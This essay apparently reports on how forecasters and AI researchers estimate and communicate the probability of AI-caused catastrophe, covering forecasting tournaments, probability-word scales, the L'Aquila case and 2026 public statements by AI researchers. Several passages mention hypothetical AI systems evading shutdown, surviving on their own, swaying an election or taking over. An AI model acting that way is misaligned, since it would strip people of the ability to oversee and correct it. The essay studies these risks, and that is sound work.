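Progress in safety theory or safety researchers becoming less worried would have reassured the concerned group most, but neither would have affected the median sceptic. Sceptics wanted demonstrations, and their estimates would have risen about tenfold if testers had found AI systems that could survive on their own, or if an AI had deliberately swung an election. Each group also cared most about whether people like themselves changed their minds.

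The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate in response to many widely discussed developments, including American economic growth averaging 4% a year, the government requiring tests of AI systems, or AI writing successful apps and academic articles.

These answers are rough because participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions. In one quick round, the concerned group said their estimate would be 37% if there were two deadly AI incidents, the second worse than the first. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, they said 17%, lower than their starting estimate. They may have taken into account that such incidents might scare governments into acting.

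### How much one answer could settle

The question about AI evading shutdown did most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one sceptic and one concerned participant:

| | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities by 2030 | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

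Between them, the two gave the discovery a probability of about 22%. The gap they should expect once they know the answer is therefore

(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) ≈ 21.6 points

which is only about one point smaller than before. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement. If testers did find these abilities, the gap between this pair would grow, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. The expected agreement comes from the more likely case in which nothing happens and the concerned participant relaxes a little.

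Sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. As with the asteroid, nobody should expect their estimate to rise on average, so someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently think they are more than 10% likely to raise that to 1% later. Several surprises together might raise sceptics' estimates much more than one would, but the study didn't cover combinations.

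### The same century or the next thousand years

Since events before 2030 explain so little of the gap, the two sides must expect different things later on. Both thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median concerned participant said 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

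Sceptics thought that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

The participants also estimated when AI might first bring about any of several bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The medians were:

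| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each row is a separate median. The concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome over the whole thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These figures are close, even though the two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170.

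Timing explains only part of this. Counting milder outcomes, with the deadline still at 2100, reduces the factor from 170 to about 5. Extending the deadline by nine centuries then reduces it to 1.3. Sceptics may therefore expect a miserable future rather than a late extinction. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. Listing bad outcomes can also inflate low estimates, as support theory predicts.

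### The score so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

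Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules suit such questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did no better than extending the trend.

The biggest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

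| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would progress, and superforecasters were further off. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the median expert expected it in 2030.

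Rapid improvement in language models was a common cause of all four results. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1, the ratio of the two columns' products.

The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

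### Why the score says little about extinction

The most accurate forecasters don't agree about extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. This may be partly because the participants were all about equally good. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to show much about what skilled people believe.

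A larger problem is that the questions with answers cover only part of the argument. If AI can cause extinction only after it becomes very powerful, then

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction | powerful AI)

where both probabilities refer to the period before 2100. Test scores and Olympiad medals bear on the first factor. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics already put that factor at 90%. If they became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, provided nothing else in their reasoning changed. The disagreement is almost entirely in the second factor, about which a mathematics medal reveals little.

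Fast progress can still affect the second factor indirectly. If powerful AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2090, there are 65 years before 2100 in which something could go wrong, instead of ten, and people have less time to prepare. So superforecasters who badly underestimated the speed of progress have some reason to raise their estimates, though how much is a matter of judgement.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A correct forecast on this question would be better evidence of who understands where AI is going than a test score would, but it wouldn't show whether such a system would kill anyone.

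### One number or several

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves. The ninth, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe under different assumptions. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years:

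| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's written account gives these medians for experts but not for superforecasters, so we can't tell from it whether the 2022 gap has narrowed. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates in the tournament may therefore reflect doubts specifically about harm on the largest scale.

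Experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. The institute recruited a different set of experts in 2026, so the lower figures that year don't show that experts have become less worried.

Separate questions for each scenario reveal disagreements that a single number hides. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and three forecasters answer as follows:

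| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| B | 10% | 42% | 2% | 6% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |

A and C agree about how dangerous AI would be at either speed of progress, and differ only about which speed to expect. A survey that asked only for the overall risk would miss this, showing just that A and B agree and that C is more optimistic. If progress turns out to be rapid, A and C will both put the risk at 10%, and B will put it at 42%. A and C could settle their dispute by waiting until 2030 to see how fast AI progresses, but A and B would need to debate what happens once AI is very capable.

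Participants in the 2022 tournament answered a similar question in a survey afterwards. Superforecasters who replied had earlier given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts 2%, a ratio of about 9. Assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, the medians for extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%, a ratio of 6. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, a ratio of about 2.3. The groups seem to have disagreed less about whether such AI would arrive than about how soon extinction might follow. The comparison is loose because the survey question didn't specify AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' 1% is the same as their median for extinction from all causes in the main tournament.

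Conditional answers are also easy to misread as cause and effect. A forecaster who believes strict AI laws would help might still give a higher risk if governments pass them by 2030, because something frightening probably prompted the laws. Similarly, slower development wouldn't necessarily remove the eight percentage points of risk between 2% and 10%. In their written explanations, panel members agreed that faster development itself adds danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act before an AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

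## How scientists communicate small probabilities of disaster

Forecasters in a tournament give their answers as numbers. Officials and the public more often hear a phrase such as "unlikely" or "a real risk", and they may interpret it quite differently from how the scientist meant it.

### Words with odds attached

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from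 about 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to fix the meanings. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they decided that intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions and cut it to five:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

The chart works badly for rare disasters because it has no phrase for a chance between zero and 2%. An analyst who judged that an attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance would have to write that it would "almost certainly not" happen, and a reader who looked up the phrase would take it to mean about 7%.

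Kent wanted to reserve the word "possible", unmodified, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Readers would know to plan for such an event, but not whether its chance was one in a million or one in two. He also saw that they would stop noticing the word if analysts used it for trivial things.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that fixed meanings gave language a false precision. They were right that many readers would never learn the chart and would keep reading the words as they always had, which Kent admitted and said he deplored. The chart never appeared in the back of the official estimates in his time, but according to a CIA book review, such lists became routine after American agencies adopted common standards in 2007.

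Some probability phrases need a chart of numerical meanings more than others, because readers agree less about what they mean. In a CIA survey of analysts and policy officers, the most common reading of "unlikely" was 20%, and about 80% of each group answered within ten percentage points of that. The most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, and only about half of each group answered within ten points of their group's most common answer.

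### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells the scientists who write its reports to use a fixed scale, and prints the scale in each report. These are its main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
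| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an author could correctly describe an event with a 0.5% chance with any of the last three terms. Even the lowest range covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion. The volcanologists' seven-point scale had the same weakness at its low end.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as the panel intends. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and said what probabilities they conveyed (Budescu, 2016). The team collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports that readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, with "very likely" taken to mean a lower probability than it should and "very unlikely" a higher one.

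For most climate findings, which scientists consider likely, this weakens the message. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that readers could underestimate both the likelihood of some events and the severity of some consequences. For a rare disaster, the same habit has the opposite effect, and "very unlikely" may alarm people more than the author intended.

Part of the shift towards 50% may come from careless answers. Errors near the bottom of a scale have more room to go up than down. If one of ten readers misreads "very unlikely" and answers 90%, while the others answer 5%, the average is 13.5%, even though nine of the ten understood the phrase. But the reader who misread it still received the wrong message.

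When Budescu and colleagues also printed the numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", readers' estimates came closer to the panel's meaning. According to Fordham Now, a publication of Budescu's university, this worked in every country studied, and readers who used different languages agreed with one another more.

A probability term needs its numerical range in the same sentence. In an experiment on the terms used by American intelligence agencies, readers' interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time with no guidance, and still only 66% of the time when the range was in brackets in the text. Showing the range only when readers moved a mouse over the term did not help much, which suggests that a table of definitions elsewhere in an IPCC report won't help many readers either.

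### Why scientists may say nothing

A scientist has to decide whether to give a warning before choosing how to word it. An engineer may think a dam has a 5% chance of failing and that its failure would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives, which would justify an expensive repair. But there is a 95% chance the dam would have held without the repair, and the engineer may then be remembered as the person who frightened a town and wasted its money.

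*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect that, if the danger does not materialize, others will see them as alarmist and hold them responsible for wasting society's resources. The paper reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, covering natural, technological and financial risks. *The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks* (Caviola, 2024) compares such warnings to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even though most journeys end without a crash.

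The pattern appeared for several kinds of risk, so it probably doesn't depend on the details of one scenario. Its effect on scientists in practice is less clear. People may expect more blame than they would get, and a scientist whose job is to issue warnings may also fear being blamed for silence.

The essay *'Tail Risk'*, on the website Ecologise, describes the reaction to a statement by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that discussed some very unlikely but severe effects of global warming. One climate scientist complained of alarmism, and another called the statement an embarrassment to the scientific community. The essay claims that most scientists fear such embarrassment, but its evidence is anecdotal and it cites no survey.

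Someone who warns of a disaster can reduce the risk to their reputation by stating its probability. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on a web forum, advises people not to dismiss someone who did this just because no disaster followed. This is sound advice for a single warning, since one non-event is almost no evidence against a forecast of 5%. But if the same person gives 40 independent warnings of 5% and no disasters follow, that outcome is more than seven times as likely under the forecasts of a rival who said 0.1% each time, and people would be right to listen less to the person who gave the warnings.

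### L'Aquila

In L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, officials made the mistake of telling people not to worry. By the end of March 2009, small earthquakes had shaken the area for months, and a local technician was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas. The government's advisory commission on major risks met in the city on 31 March. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

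Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

The reassuring claim about energy was wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, about the size of the largest earlier tremor, so the swarm could not have released much of the stored energy. Residents heard the reassurance rather than the more careful statements the experts had made at the meeting. According to the minutes, one expert said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

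Prosecutors argued that the reassurance had caused deaths. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, and relatives testified that victims had stayed in bed because of what they had heard. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It upheld part of De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld these rulings a year later.

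The original charge was that the experts had assessed the danger poorly and told the public too little about it. Newspapers often described the trial as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which no seismologist can do. Whether or not their conduct was a crime, the experts could have said that the danger had risen but was still low.

Destructive earthquakes had struck L'Aquila in 1349, 1461 and 1703, or about three times in 660 years. That gives a chance of roughly 1 in 11,000 for any particular week. If a swarm makes a large earthquake 100 times as likely (an assumption for this example, which seismologists would replace with an estimate from earlier swarms), the chance for the coming week is a little under 1%. An official could then have said:

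*A destructive earthquake this week is about 100 times as likely as usual, but there is still about a 99% chance that it won't happen. We can't tell you when the danger will pass. If your house is old and built of stone, consider sleeping somewhere else.*

The warning needs both figures, because "a hundred times as likely" alone would suggest that the city should be evacuated, and "a 99% chance that it won't happen" alone would suggest that no precaution is needed. At 1%, evacuating everyone would be unnecessary about 99 times in 100, but a night in a car is only a small inconvenience for a family. Advising people in old houses to sleep in their cars lets those most at risk take a simple precaution, without requiring officials to choose between evacuating everyone and telling everyone to relax.

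### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened their language for the press. This is one person's account, but if he is right, the reluctance that Caviola and colleagues found exists in AI companies too.

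Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

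Hubinger was clearer than most because he named the outcome and a time period, and presented the number as his own opinion. But "more than 10%" is only a lower limit, so 11% and 90% would both fit. The word "could" is also ambiguous, since a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone is much less alarming than a 10% chance that it *does*. Most readers took him to mean the second, and they were probably right.

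He also left out what would have to happen first. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) quotes a second post, in which he said that current models posed a low risk and that he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. It doesn't give his probability of that happening within ten years. He might have thought superintelligence was almost certain but usually survivable, or unlikely but usually fatal.

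News reports changed the claim further. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and added that this was the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from the posts quoted. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly gave the period as the next decade, but the summary at the top said "this decade". If that means by the end of 2030, the period is less than half as long, and a 10% risk over ten years would, at a constant rate, be only about 4% by then.

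The same day, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he too put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), Hinton answered that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate" and warned that "nobody knows how to estimate it". When the presenter repeated the number, he said yes.

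Hinton had not exactly made an estimate, since the outcome, the number and the period all came from the presenter's question. He called 10% "not unreasonable", but he might have said the same of 3% or 30%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see what grounds he had for ruling out 1%. He may have meant only that nobody could justify being so confident of safety. Under Kent's rule, an expert who thinks the odds can't be estimated should say only that extinction is "possible", though few journalists would have reported that.

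Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that Hinton used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years and now thinks in terms of perhaps ten or less. The article doesn't make clear whether he meant the time until machines surpass people or the time until extinction.

His numbers have varied. In an interview summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Later in September 2026, he put the risk of catastrophic harm at 10–20%, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Both times he called the numbers gut feelings. They are less inconsistent than they look, because at a constant rate, a 20% chance over 20 years is about 10.6% over ten. But catastrophic harm need not kill everyone, so the match may be a coincidence.

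Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that such predictions were not science. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). He was right that no research produced the 10% estimate, but none produced his own estimate of a 0% chance that AI would destroy the world by 2030 either. The two men also disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because someone could think extinction by 2030 almost impossible and still give it a 10% chance by 2036.

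Hinton answered that he was not making a prediction. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, he explained that he meant the number to convey a serious risk of unknown size, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. If so, "serious possibility" would have meant nearly the same thing, but listeners had no way to know he was using the number that way.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had just joined the board of its foundation, first described the risk from AI without a number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", a phrase as open to interpretation as Kent's. He gave a number in later lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that he thought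 the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

| | Outcome | Chance | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Ten years | None given |
| Hinton, *Newsnight* | AI kills all humans | 10% "not unreasonable" | Ten years, from the question | None given |
| Huang | AI destroys the world | 0% | By 2030 | None given |
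| Christiano | AI takes over | About 50% | None given | AI built as fast and easily as possible |

The numbers alone are not enough to rank these four people by how worried they are. Christiano's is the highest, but it is for a scenario in which people take few precautions, and some people might survive a takeover.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points to another misunderstanding. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. The public compares it with the risks of planes and medicines, where engineers and regulators have measured failure rates and would never accept 10%. By then, Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, and most viewers had presumably never heard AI researchers discuss such numbers.

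### What to put beside the number

Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who think these probabilities should not guide policy, would leave the number out. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly calls for examining the paths to catastrophe and the assumptions behind seemingly precise claims. But a speaker who drops the number will still describe the likelihood with a word, and the experiments on the IPCC's scale show that readers will turn that word into a probability of their own. Giving both the word and the number is better, but a number looks like a measurement, so the speaker has to explain where it came from.

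The experiments tested only that one addition. The case for the others rests on the mistakes people made without them.

The outcome and an end date are the easiest details to add. "Every human dead by September 2036" takes six words and would have prevented the confusion over "this decade". Milder outcomes take much longer to define precisely. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", people repeating the answer left out disempowerment. A separate number for extinction would be easier to quote correctly than one number for a long definition.

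A probability can easily lose its condition when it is reported, so that "50% if we build AI as fast as possible" becomes "50%" in a headline. A speaker can guard against this by also giving an overall probability, which accounts for how likely people are to be more careful. But the audience then has two numbers to remember and may mix them up.

Scientists who give a probability should say how they reached it, even if they say only that it is "my own judgement". This makes them sound less authoritative, and Hinton's "gut feeling" was easy for Huang to criticise. Without the explanation, though, people may assume that a Nobel Prize winner has done a calculation. Scientists should also say how much other informed people disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Some listeners may choose whichever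 figure they prefer, but giving only one would hide the disagreement.

Comparisons with familiar risks make a small probability easier to understand, but they can lead people to give lower estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute's list of rare events probably did. Hinton's comparison with a car has a different drawback, since a passenger can avoid the risk by refusing to get in.

A researcher who held Hubinger's view might put all this together as follows:

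*I think there is about a 15% chance that AI will have killed every human by September 2036. That is my own judgement, not a calculation, and it allows for the chance that governments slow things down. If they don't, I'd say 20%. Many people who have studied this think the risk is below 1%.*

That is more than 50 words, while the sentence Hubinger posted has ten. A newspaper would probably print only the first of the four sentences, so the researcher should put the outcome, the date and "I think" in that one.
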